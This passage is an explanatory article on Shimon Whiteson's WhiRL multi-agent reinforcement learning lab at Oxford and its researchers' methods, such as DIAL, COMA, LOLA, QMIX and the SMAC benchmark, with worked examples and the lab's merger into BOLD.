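# Shimon Whiteson's WhiRL lab at Oxford and the cooperative-AI researchers it trained

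## The Oxford lab, its members and its research problem

The Whiteson Research Lab (WhiRL) is Shimon Whiteson's machine-learning group at the University of Oxford. It studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Much of its best-known work is in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn at once and each one's actions affect the others' results. Jakob Foerster, Tabish Rashid, Mikayel Samvelyan, Gregory Farquhar, Luisa Zintgraf and Christian Schroeder de Witt all worked in the lab or with it.

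In December 2020 a different group of researchers gave the name Cooperative AI to a programme of research on how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare. The programme overlaps in subject with the lab's work, but it is hard to say how much the lab influenced it, partly because the lab mostly studied teams whose members share the same goal, and the programme's founders wanted to study more than such teams.

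### Whiteson and his group

According to the biography on the WhiRL website, Whiteson finished his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2007, taught for eight years at the University of Amsterdam and came to Oxford as an associate professor in 2015. He has also worked in industry while at Oxford. Waymo, the self-driving-car company, bought his spin-out Latent Logic in 2019, and Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 136* (2025) still introduced him in December 2025 as both an Oxford professor and a senior staff research scientist at Waymo UK. According to an unconfirmed report from May 2026, he is moving to Google DeepMind to lead a new multi-agent learning team while keeping his Oxford chair. DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning* (2026), an advert for a post in London, is consistent with that report but does not name him.

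Whiteson gave practical reasons for working on cooperation. In a talk abstract in the University of Edinburgh's *25 March 2019* (2019), he argued that many real problems, such as routing packets through a network or coordinating autonomous vehicles, are naturally cooperative multi-agent systems. Microsoft's *Reinforcement Learning for Gaming* describes another application, a joint project with Whiteson to scale up cooperative methods so that teams of video game characters could learn to complete tasks together.

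Foerster had different reasons for taking up the subject. He told the podcast TalkRL in 2023 that when he began his doctorate, deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks) was becoming popular, but few people had noticed that putting several learning agents together was a problem worth studying. He suspected that interaction between intelligent agents had driven the growth of intelligence, and that language was the highest form of that interaction. If both men's accounts are right, the lab began studying multiple agents partly because of a student's hunch and partly because of the professor's applications, which suggests that Whiteson gave his students some room to choose their questions. In January 2025 Whiteson shared a post against long working hours and joked that he felt morally obliged to do as little work as possible, as an example to his students.

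In an undated University of Oxford profile, he says that AI could help with intractable economic, environmental and social problems, but that the risk is "that it is monopolised by the rich and powerful" and so makes existing inequalities worse. The lab's algorithms do not directly address who owns the technology.

WhiRL's people page lists seven postdoctoral researchers and 21 students for the DPhil, Oxford's name for the PhD. The DPhil students include Foerster, Rashid, Farquhar, Zintgraf and Schroeder de Witt. Other pages confirm that Whiteson supervised Foerster (Robohub's *learning for collaboration not competition*, 2022), Farquhar (his own site) and Rashid (his Microsoft profile). Rashid's profile also says that he left for Microsoft in 2022.

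Samvelyan is the exception. His name is not on the people page, and he took a master's degree at Oxford but his PhD at University College London (UCL). He is the first author of the paper that introduced the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small video-game battles for testing cooperative agents (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). Whiteson is listed last, the position usually given to the senior researcher. Rashid, Schroeder de Witt, Farquhar and Foerster are also co-authors, so five of the six worked on the paper. Samvelyan is also the second author, after Rashid, of a paper on the lab's QMIX algorithm that TalkRL's *Shimon Whiteson* lists among its references. It is unclear whether he was ever formally a member of the group, so "close collaborator" is the safest description.

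Tim Rocktäschel (now a professor at UCL), Wendelin Boehmer and Bei Peng were postdocs in the lab. Mingfei Sun held his postdoc jointly with Microsoft. Yannis Assael worked with Foerster on an early paper about learned communication. Ellis, a later student, describes himself as a member of both WhiRL and FLAIR, the group Foerster later founded at Oxford, so the two groups' membership overlapped.

### A team with one reward and partial views

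Suppose two warehouse robots have to lift a long crate, one at each end. Each has a camera that covers only its own end, and each end is clear nine times in ten, independently of the other. On each attempt, a robot either lifts or waits, and it must wait if its end is blocked. The robots share a single score. If both lift, they score 10. If only one lifts, the crate tips and they lose 2. If neither lifts, they score 0.

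A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. The best policy for each robot is to lift whenever its own end is clear. Both ends are clear 81% of the time, which adds 8.1 points to the pair's average. Exactly one is clear 18% of the time, which subtracts 0.36 and leaves an average of 7.74. A single controller with both camera feeds would hold back whenever either end was blocked and would average 8.1. The robots lose the 0.36 points because each acts on a partial view, and training can't recover them unless the robots can signal to each other.

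The standard model of such tasks is the Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. It has the following parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in (which ends of the crate are clear, in the example);
- n agents, each of which picks an action at every step, so that the picks together form a joint action;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the joint action (this is what "Markov" means);
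- one reward, r, that depends on the state and the joint action and that all the agents share;
- for each agent, an observation that reveals only part of the state.

Each agent's policy can use only that agent's own history of observations and actions. The goal is to find the n policies that together maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

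Treating the whole team as one large agent that picks joint actions has two problems. The finished robots may have no central controller, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of n agents has m actions, there are mⁿ joint actions. The two robots have only four, but five agents with ten actions each have 100,000, and ten such agents have ten billion. A learner that needs a separate estimate for every joint action in every state will never try most of them. With separate policies, five agents each choose among only ten actions, 50 in all.

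If each agent learns alone and treats its teammates as part of the environment, the agents can fail to learn to cooperate. In the crate example, with both ends clear, the left robot might lift only one time in ten early in training. For the right robot, lifting then earns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 on average, while waiting earns −0.2, so it learns to wait. That gives the left robot even less reason to lift, and the pair can settle into leaving the crate on the floor, although they could score 10 by lifting together. If the left robot had lifted more than one time in seven, lifting would have been the better choice for the right one too. The value of an action therefore depends on how much the partner has learned. Foerster told TalkRL that the guarantees of ordinary machine learning break down because the other agents keep changing the problem, which is known as non-stationarity.

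A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which agent earned it. When the crate tips, both robots receive −2, even if one of them did exactly the right thing. Working out how much each agent contributed to the team's reward is called credit assignment. It gets harder as teams grow, because the effect of one agent's choice is harder to separate from the effects of everyone else's. In a talk at the University of Edinburgh, Whiteson listed credit assignment among the field's key challenges, along with representing and learning joint value functions, which estimate the future reward a team can expect from each joint action.

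Several of the lab's cooperative methods use a compromise called centralised training with decentralised execution. Teams usually train in a simulator, so the learning algorithm can use the full state and all the agents' actions to evaluate what each agent did. After training, each agent acts on its own observations alone. In the crate example, the simulator records that the left robot waited, so the algorithm need not attribute the tipping to the robot on the right. Foerster and his co-authors used the extra information to estimate a single agent's contribution. In QMIX, Rashid and his co-authors used it to combine one estimate per agent into an estimate of the team's expected reward.

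The compromise assumes that somebody trains the whole team, which Foerster acknowledged simplifies matters a great deal. He told TalkRL that if one designer controls every policy in a fully cooperative team, the problem is to find the policies with the highest team return, which is as easy to state as a single-agent problem, though not as easy to solve. He thought that games between two players with exactly opposed interests were also easy to state, since any equilibrium strategy (one that leaves neither player a reason to change) protects against every opponent. The problem is harder to state when interests only partly agree, or when an agent must cooperate with a partner whose policy its own designers cannot set.

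### What Cooperative AI asks for

Those harder cases are central to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out a research programme for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Allan Dafoe was then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and most of his co-authors were at DeepMind. The paper defines Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and his co-authors wanted a technically precise definition because they feared the term would otherwise become hard to distinguish from "aligned", "trustworthy" or "beneficial" AI.

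Dafoe and colleagues sort problems partly by how far the parties' interests agree. In games of common interest, all players gain or lose together, as the two robots do. In games of mixed motives, their interests partly agree and partly conflict. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both betray than if neither does. In games of pure conflict, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so there is no joint welfare to improve. Dafoe and colleagues expected much research on multi-agent systems to concentrate on pure common interest, and argued that work on mixed motives would have to complement it, because that is where "problems of trust, deception, and commitment arise".

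They also name four capabilities that cooperation needs, and they illustrate each of them with self-driving cars:

- **Understanding** covers other agents' beliefs, incentives and abilities: has the pedestrian with the phone noticed the car?
- **Communication** includes building a shared language and overcoming mistrust, and the example is whether a car can read a police officer's wave.
- **Commitment** means removing the temptation to go back on a deal. A driver may open a gap for another car only if that car will cross the lane and not stay in it.
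- **Institutions** are social structures that promote cooperation, from informal norms to legal systems. For traffic, a well-designed congestion charge would count.

Autonomous vehicles were also one of Whiteson's standard examples. His abstract describes them as a cooperative system, which in the lab's models means that they share one reward. In the vignette by Dafoe and colleagues, the vehicles belong to different people, and one driver may "defect" by taking a parking space that another has been waiting for. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a Dec-POMDP is a close model of a fleet with one owner but not of a public road.

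Agents in the lab's main model share a single reward, which limits which of the four capabilities the model can exercise. The agents still have to understand one another and may need to communicate. But they have no motive to lie to a teammate or break a promise, so commitment hardly comes up, and institutions matter only as conventions for coordinating the team. The model also leaves little room for the dangers of cooperative skill that the 2020 paper raises, such as its use to exclude or coerce outsiders. The lab's team methods therefore count as Cooperative AI, but they belong to the part that the field's founders thought least neglected. Foerster's work on learners with conflicting interests, which he began as a student, is closer to what the founders said was missing.

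The programme has since attracted money. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a funding call of up to $10 million with the Cooperative AI Foundation and other funders.

### The merger into BOLD

On 23 June 2026 the British government's research funder, UKRI, announced two new AI laboratories, which would share up to £60 million. Oxford hosts one of them, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), with UCL and Imperial College London as partners. Ntumba, in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, puts BOLD's share at £30 million. UKRI initially promised each lab around £8 million and made the rest depend on an assessment in autumn 2026.

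The academic leads pledged to "combine their individual labs" and run BOLD as one body, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*. After the launch event, the university's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call* named the five groups that the programme connects into a single lab: FLAIR, WhiRL, DARK, AIRL and LASP. Neither announcement gives a date for WhiRL to stop operating under its own name, so it is best described as part of BOLD.

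Foerster, Whiteson's former student, is the founding director of the body that absorbs Whiteson's lab. Rocktäschel, a former WhiRL postdoc, is also in the core leadership. Whiteson's role looks smaller. The University of Oxford's *Professor Anisoara Calinescu and Professor Shimon Whiteson join new UK AI research* says he will be part of the interdisciplinary team, and he is not among the five leaders the university credits with opening the festival.

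None of BOLD's three research pillars is named after multi-agent cooperation. "Beyond backpropagation" covers ways to train AI without backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting neural networks, in the hope of using less computing power, memory and energy. "Embodied learning" concerns robots that must adapt with limited data. "Human-centric learning and discovery" comes closest to the old subject. It involves training AI systems to work with people, for instance as "co-scientists" that help a research team generate and test ideas. Whiteson's interests had been moving toward the first pillar before the merger. In November 2025 he announced joint work on evolution strategies for models with billions of parameters. These strategies improve a model by trying random variations of it instead of using backpropagation.

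## Jakob Foerster: credit in teams, communication and learning opponents

Foerster's doctoral thesis, *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), has three parts, on learning to collaborate, to communicate and to reciprocate. Each part includes one well-known paper that Whiteson co-wrote. According to the acknowledgements, Nando de Freitas, a researcher at both Oxford and Google DeepMind, co-advised Foerster with Whiteson during the first year only. De Freitas co-wrote the communication paper but neither of the later two. Farquhar, whom Foerster calls an "alter-ego" for much of the doctorate, shared first authorship of the collaboration paper. Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, was a mentor on the reciprocation paper.

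### Messages that pass gradients

The two crate robots lost points because neither could tell the other what it saw. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) gave teams of agents a communication channel but no language, and tested whether they could invent one. This is hard because a useful message earns no reward unless the receiver already knows how to act on it, and the receiver can't learn that until the messages mean something.

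Their simpler method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats sending a message as one more action to learn by trial and error. It gets stuck in a small example from the paper. Two agents each see a 0 or a 1, the first sends one bit, and the second makes a choice that earns the team +1 or −1 depending on both digits. Until the agents share a code, every message earns 0 on average, so the sender has nothing to learn from.

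The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), gives the sender more information than whether the team failed. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change to each number inside the network would alter the final error. The training algorithm uses these gradients to adjust the network and reduce the error. During training, DIAL connects the sender's output directly to the receiver's network, so the message becomes a number inside one large network. The algorithm can then calculate gradients backwards from the receiver's error, through the message, to the sender. These gradients show whether a slightly higher or lower message would have helped.

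After training, the channel carries only 0 or 1. The receiver gets 1 when the sender's raw output is above zero and 0 otherwise. During training, the receiver gets the raw output with noise added, squashed into the range between 0 and 1 by the logistic function. The noise teaches the sender to keep its outputs far from zero, so rounding them later loses little. With a noise level of 2, which the paper used in most experiments, a raw output of 0.1 can easily arrive as anything from 0.13 to 0.89, which is unreadable, while a raw output of 6 mostly arrives above 0.98.

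The best-known test was a riddle in which a warden each day takes one randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch, the prisoners' only means of communication. Any prisoner in the room may declare that everyone has now visited. They all go free if that is true and die if it is false. The riddle has a hundred prisoners, but Foerster and colleagues simulated three prisoners over six days and four over ten. Even with four, each prisoner has 4^88,572 possible policies by the paper's formula.

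With three prisoners, both methods found the best possible policy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL was much faster when all the agents shared one network. With four prisoners, DIAL with a shared network beat everything else, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that had no channel. But DIAL with separate networks did only about as well as RIAL, so sharing a network seems to have mattered about as much as passing gradients. A harder task gives better evidence that passing gradients helps. Agents had to tell each other which handwritten digit they saw, one bit at a time, and DIAL reached the best possible score while RIAL failed to learn.

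Foerster later told TalkRL that training large language models on human text had turned out to be a faster way to reach roughly human-level reasoning than having agents invent language from scratch. He still saw a use for invented codes where communication is noisy and takes up scarce resources, for example between small devices.

### COMA: what one agent's choice was worth

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) addresses credit assignment. In its method, COMA, each agent has an actor, which is its policy. A single critic, used only during training, takes the full state and all agents' actions as input and estimates Q(s, u), the team's expected return from taking joint action u in state s.

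For each agent a, COMA then computes an advantage:

Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) · Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′))

The sum runs over every action u′ that agent a could have taken, weighted by the probability πᵃ that the agent's policy gives it after the history τᵃ, with the teammates' actions u⁻ᵃ held fixed. The advantage is therefore the value of the team's actual actions minus the average value if only this agent had chosen again. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

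Suppose an agent has two equally likely actions, worth 10 and 4 to the team given what its teammates did. The baseline is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the first action has an advantage of 3 and the second of −3. If a teammate's mistake lowers the team's reward by 6 whatever this agent does, the two actions are worth 4 and −2, the baseline falls to 1, and the first action still has an advantage of 3. If the algorithm had instead subtracted a fixed average of 7 for the state, the better action would have scored 4 − 7 = −3, and the agent would have learned to avoid it because of its teammate's mistake.

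The idea of comparing a team's reward with a counterfactual predates COMA. Wolpert and Tumer developed "difference rewards", which give each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have got had that agent taken some default action. This usually requires extra simulations and someone to choose the default. COMA instead gets the comparison from its critic, a network that takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each of the agent's own actions, so it doesn't need a separate output for every joint action.

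*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits COMA with introducing both the centralised critic and the counterfactual baseline. Credit for the critic should probably be shared, since Foerster and colleagues themselves noted that Lowe and others had proposed centralised critics at the same time, though without addressing credit assignment.

The tests were small battles in the original StarCraft, two years before SMAC. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only as far as its weapons could reach. The game's built-in AI controlled an equal enemy team. The table gives the percentage of battles won. The middle column is the most informative comparison because its method also had a central critic but subtracted an ordinary estimate of the state's value.

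| Team | Independent learners (better of two) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA, average | COMA, best agents | Hand-coded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 98 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 95 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 98 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 65 | 63 |

The counterfactual baseline raised the win rate by between 4 and 10 percentage points on every map. The reported 95% confidence intervals overlap on all but the wraith map, so the gain is convincing more because it appeared on every map than because of its size. On the mixed team of dragoons and zealots, COMA's average was well below that of a simple rule that ran the units into range and had them all attack one enemy at a time. Foerster and colleagues described COMA's best agents as competitive with earlier controllers that saw the whole map. That is fair for five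 marines, where COMA's best agents won 95% of games and the earlier controllers won 100%, but not for the mixed team, where the figures were 65% and 90%.

### LOLA: learning with an opponent who learns

Both of those methods assume a shared reward. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), dropped that assumption. Foerster did the work at OpenAI, where his joint first author, Richard Chen, and Igor Mordatch also worked. The other co-authors were Abbeel, Whiteson and Maruan Al-Shedivat of Carnegie Mellon, so only part of the credit for LOLA belongs to the Oxford lab.

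An ordinary or "naive" learner improves its own return as if the other player's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent asks what its return will be after the other player has taken its next learning step. Call the two players' policy parameters θ¹ and θ², and their expected returns V¹ and V². Player 1 assumes that player 2 is about to change θ² by η∇₂V², a small step in the direction that most increases player 2's own return. Player 1 then updates its policy as follows:

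θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

Here δ and η are step sizes. The first added term is ordinary learning. The second is the "shaping" in opponent shaping. It multiplies how much player 1 gains or loses when player 2's policy changes (∇₂V¹) by how player 1's own policy alters the direction in which player 2 learns (∇₁∇₂V²).

In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get −1 each, two who defect get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −3. In a single round, defecting always scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. In the repeated game, a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Naive learners treat the other player's policy as fixed and take the extra point for defecting, so both end up defecting constantly.

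A LOLA agent can do better by making its cooperation conditional. Suppose it moves toward tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Against a tit-for-tat player, constant cooperation earns −1 per round. Constant defection earns 0 once and −2 after that, a discounted average of −1.92 at the paper's discount factor of 0.96. The other player's next learning step therefore points toward cooperation, which benefits the LOLA agent, and the second term rewards the agent for causing that step.

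Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, against 20.8% for pairs of naive learners. The tit-for-tat figure is not quite a cooperation rate, but the rewards show a similar difference. LOLA pairs got −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, while naive pairs got −1.98, close to full defection. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, the figures for LOLA pairs fell to 66.4% and −1.17. In a mixed pair, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners would have, though the LOLA agent gained more.

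The evidence from more complex games is weaker. In the Coin Game, two agents on a grid each earn a point for any coin they take, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent two points. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, while naive learners took coins indiscriminately. That share fell to about 60% when the LOLA agents had to infer each other's policies from behaviour. Yu and others later found that a LOLA variant achieved no significant results even in a simplified, fully cooperative version of the game.

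### Objections and the model-free reply

LOLA models its opponent as a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong about the other. *COLA* (Willi, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself. Foerster and Whiteson had helped to diagnose the problem earlier, in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018). *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) explains that their fix blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

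This can go badly in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and lose 100 points each if neither swerves. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found that a LOLA agent tends to drive straight to teach the other to swerve. That works on most learners, but two LOLA agents playing against each other averaged −85.96 points.

Lu and Willi, who wrote the paper with Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, had two further objections to LOLA: it looks only a step or so ahead, and it relies on second derivatives, which are noisy to estimate. Their alternative, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole training run as a larger game in which each move is the choice of a policy for an entire episode. The opponent learns from that episode using its own learning rule, and then M-FOS chooses again. M-FOS's score is its total reward over all the episodes (100 of them in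 the prisoner's dilemma), and it learns by ordinary trial and error how different sequences of policies affect what the opponent learns. It doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule, but it does have to train against many fresh copies of the opponent, which is easy in a simulator and much harder with a rival company's system.

M-FOS cooperated with itself in the repeated prisoner's dilemma (−1.01 each) after a training schedule that began with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. Against a naive learner, it scored −0.51 and its opponent scored −2.14, which is worse than mutual defection. In the headline result against LOLA, M-FOS scored −0.73 and LOLA −2.09, but Lu and colleagues tried two optimisation methods and reported the better one for each match. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA cooperated, scoring about −1.03 and −1.02.

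M-FOS answers the technical objections but raises a different worry, because an agent better at shaping others is also better at extorting them. Cooperation emerged only when the other agent could resist. Dafoe and colleagues had warned in 2020 that cooperative skills could serve coercion, and this result looks like a small, clear example.

Researchers have since extended opponent shaping beyond such games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies it to agents built on language models, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies it to investment.

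### Cooperation from varied opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that most of this machinery is unnecessary. They trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma using fairly standard reinforcement learning. The agents were sequence models, which base each action on the whole history of the game so far. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed opponents with randomly drawn policies, without being told which kind it faced.

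The agents learned to cooperate, and Weis and colleagues worked out why in stages. An agent that faced varied opponents learned to work out during the game whom it was playing and to adjust. Because it learned quickly within each game, it was open to extortion, and a new agent that trained only against a frozen copy of it learned to extort it. When two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation.

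Two controls support this account. Agents ended in mutual defection if they trained only against another learner, or if they knew from the start whom they were facing and so didn't have to infer it. The study therefore supports the idea behind LOLA, that self-interested agents can come to cooperate by shaping each other's learning, but it suggests that the shaping doesn't have to be written into the algorithm. Weis and colleagues hope the same will hold for large foundation models, which also adapt to their input and train on varied data, but their experiments used only small networks and a single two-player game.

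### Facebook and partners who have never met

After his doctorate, Foerster joined Facebook AI Research in California, where he developed the problem of zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must cooperate at first meeting with a partner it has not trained with. He told TalkRL that he wanted to use computers to support people instead of beating them at competitive games. He sees helping someone as a cooperative task in which the machine cannot observe the person's exact goals or choose their policy. Agents trained only with each other tend to fail at this task because they rely on private conventions.

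*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine identical levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1, but strangers who each pick one of the nine will match only one time in nine, averaging 0.11. They should both pull the tenth lever and score 0.9. Other-Play, on which Foerster was a lead author, finds this answer by shuffling the interchangeable parts of the task separately for each agent during training. A convention such as "always the third lever" stops working because the partner's third lever is a different one, and only strategies that still work after the shuffling earn a reward.

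The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which the interchangeable parts are the card colours. Players see everyone's cards but their own and have to give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. Standard agents scored 23.97 with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with partners from separate training runs. Other-Play raised the score with separately trained partners to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with an extra training task designed for Hanabi. Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading conventional agent. They averaged 15.75 with Other-Play and 9.15 with the conventional agent. The trial was small, but Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

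Other-Play works only if someone specifies which parts of a task are interchangeable. It also has a theoretical gap. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, including Foerster, showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that several incompatible strategies can all be best by Other-Play's standard, so two strangers may settle on different ones. A tie-breaking rule fixes this mathematically, but zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking. They therefore concluded that the formal problem did not capture the original aim.

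### FLAIR

According to his University of Oxford staff page, Foerster returned to Oxford in autumn 2021, to the department of engineering science, where he led FLAIR until it became part of BOLD. By 2023 he expected close to half of the group's new papers to involve open-endedness or the automatic design of training environments. He regards automatic environment design as a multi-agent problem too, because one learner sets the tasks and another tries to solve them.

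In January 2025, Foerster told April Cashin-Garbutt in *Deep RL and the future of AI* that academic groups could now run experiments about 1,000 times faster than before. The gain comes from running the simulated environment on the same graphics processor as the learning agent, which avoids passing data back and forth. This is especially useful for opponent shaping, which he listed among the problems his lab was working on, because a single trial can consist of another agent's entire training run.

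He had also returned to Meta part-time in September 2024 to help build a team working on multi-agent approaches to general intelligence. One of his aims was to "leapfrog" the closed-source AI companies, whose accumulation of power he disliked. He called open science his only long-term hope for AI safety, because publishing everything lets researchers find weaknesses and build defences. He accepted that someone could misuse his lab's algorithms, so his argument depends on open code helping defenders more than attackers.

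## Rashid, Samvelyan and Farquhar: QMIX and the StarCraft benchmark

COMA's critic has to evaluate whole joint actions, which becomes impractical with more than a handful of agents. In *QMIX*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to use the extra information available during training that takes less computation. Their method combines one estimate per agent, an approach known as value factorisation. Rashid and Samvelyan shared first authorship, and the other authors were Farquhar, Foerster, Schroeder de Witt and Whiteson.

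### How QMIX combines the agents' estimates

QMIX works as follows:

1. Each agent has a neural network that takes the agent's current observation and last action, keeps a memory of earlier ones, and outputs a value Qₐ for every action the agent could take.
2. During training, a mixing network takes the values of the actions that the agents actually chose and combines them into a single number, Q_tot, which estimates the team's expected return.
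3. Further networks, called hypernetworks, take the full state and produce the mixing network's weights. QMIX uses the absolute value of each output, so no weight is ever negative.
4. The algorithm compares Q_tot with the reward the team received plus the discounted Q_tot of the best next joint action. It then adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared difference.

After training, the agents need neither the mixing network nor the full state. Each one simply picks the action with the highest Qₐ.

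This is safe because the weights are never negative, so Q_tot can't fall when one agent's value rises and everything else stays the same. This condition, ∂Q_tot/∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a, is called monotonicity. In any joint action, replacing one agent's action with the one with the highest Qₐ therefore can't lower Q_tot. Repeating this for every agent in turn gives the combination of all the agents' highest-valued actions, so no joint action has a higher Q_tot than that combination. Five agents with ten actions each can find the best of 100,000 joint actions by comparing 50 numbers. Each training step needs this shortcut too, because it has to find the best next joint action.

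QMIX feeds the state into the hypernetworks and not directly into the mixing network because monotonicity should apply to the agents' values but not to facts about the world. More enemies on the map, for example, may be good or bad for the team's prospects.

### The two-step game

An earlier method, value decomposition networks (VDN), by Sunehag and others, added the agents' values. Addition is also monotonic, but it can represent far fewer situations. Rashid and colleagues showed the difference with a small game for two agents. In the first step, agent 1 chooses which of two games they will play in the second step. In the first game, every pair of actions gives a reward of 7. In the second, the agents get 8 if both play B, 1 if they play different actions and 0 if both play A. The best plan is for agent 1 to choose the second game and for both agents to play B.

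VDN can't represent the second game. If the team's value is a sum, the values of "both A" and "both B" must add up to the same total as the values of the two mixed pairs, but here the totals are 8 and 2. VDN's closest fit valued "both B" at 6.51. That is still the highest value within the second game, so the agents would have played it correctly, but it is lower than 7, so VDN chose the safe game and earned 7. QMIX learned the payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8 almost exactly and earned 8. It can do this because its mixing function can be nonlinear. If each agent's value is 0 for A and 1 for B, the mixing network only has to turn a total of 0 into 0, 1 into 1 and 2 into 8, which is an increasing function. Both methods trained on completely random play and saw every outcome, so VDN failed because of the values it could represent.

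### Where monotonicity fails, and Weighted QMIX

Monotonicity also limits the payoffs QMIX can represent, because it requires each agent's ranking of its actions to stay the same whatever its teammates do at that moment. Suppose two agents each have three actions, and they get 8 if both play the first action, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The first action is best if the partner also plays it and worst otherwise, so no monotonic function fits these payoffs exactly. The crate task with both ends clear has the same structure, though there the closest monotonic fit still ranks lifting together first.

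Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, used this three-by-three game to explain how QMIX can go wrong. In their example, QMIX estimates the 8 as −12, gets every other outcome right, and so chooses an outcome worth 0. That fit has a squared error of 400, but another monotonic fit, which keeps the 8 and estimates the other eight outcomes at −6, has an error of 288, so the example doesn't quite work. The problem is real, though, and a variant used by Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrates it. They changed two of the zeros, one to 3 (both agents play the second action) and one to 5 (both play the third). The closest monotonic fit that ranks the 8 highest now has an error of 410, while one that estimates the 8 at −8 and ranks the 5 highest has an error of 326.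 An algorithm that minimises total error will choose the second fit and therefore the outcome worth 5.

Weighted QMIX gives less weight to errors in the estimates for bad joint actions, because the team only needs to identify its best one. In the same variant, suppose errors on every joint action except the best count for only a tenth as much. The error of the fit that ranks the 8 highest drops to 41, while the other fit's error drops only to 263, because nearly all of it comes from the wrong estimate of the 8.

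In practice nobody knows the best joint action in advance, so the algorithm has to estimate which ones might be best. To do this, it trains a second estimate of the team's value with no monotonicity constraint. One version gives full weight to any joint action whose value Q_tot seems to underestimate, and another to any that seems better than the current choice. Every other joint action gets a smaller weight, α. Rashid and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, some value of α always recovers the best joint action.

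They then tested both versions on a hunting task with eight agents. Two agents had to catch a prey together, and the team lost 2 points if an agent tried alone. QMIX never learned to earn a positive score, while both weighted versions solved the task. They also performed better than QMIX under a lot of random exploration, which makes QMIX use its limited accuracy on many poor joint actions. But Weighted QMIX failed on the StarCraft map corridor, where QMIX had some success, until Rashid and colleagues changed the design of the second estimate.

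Tao and colleagues later found a small game in which the version based on the current choice doesn't reliably stay with the best joint action, whatever the value of α. The 2020 guarantee therefore seems less general than it first looked. Weighted QMIX also stopped performing well when they raised the penalty for hunting alone to 5 points.

### SMAC

Comparing QMIX with other methods required a shared test. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues complained that researchers in the field mostly used one-off toy problems, sometimes tuned to their own algorithm, which made progress hard to measure. To address this, they introduced SMAC, which uses StarCraft II but leaves out the economy and large-scale strategy of the full game. As in COMA's tests, each agent controls one unit in a short battle against the game's built-in AI.

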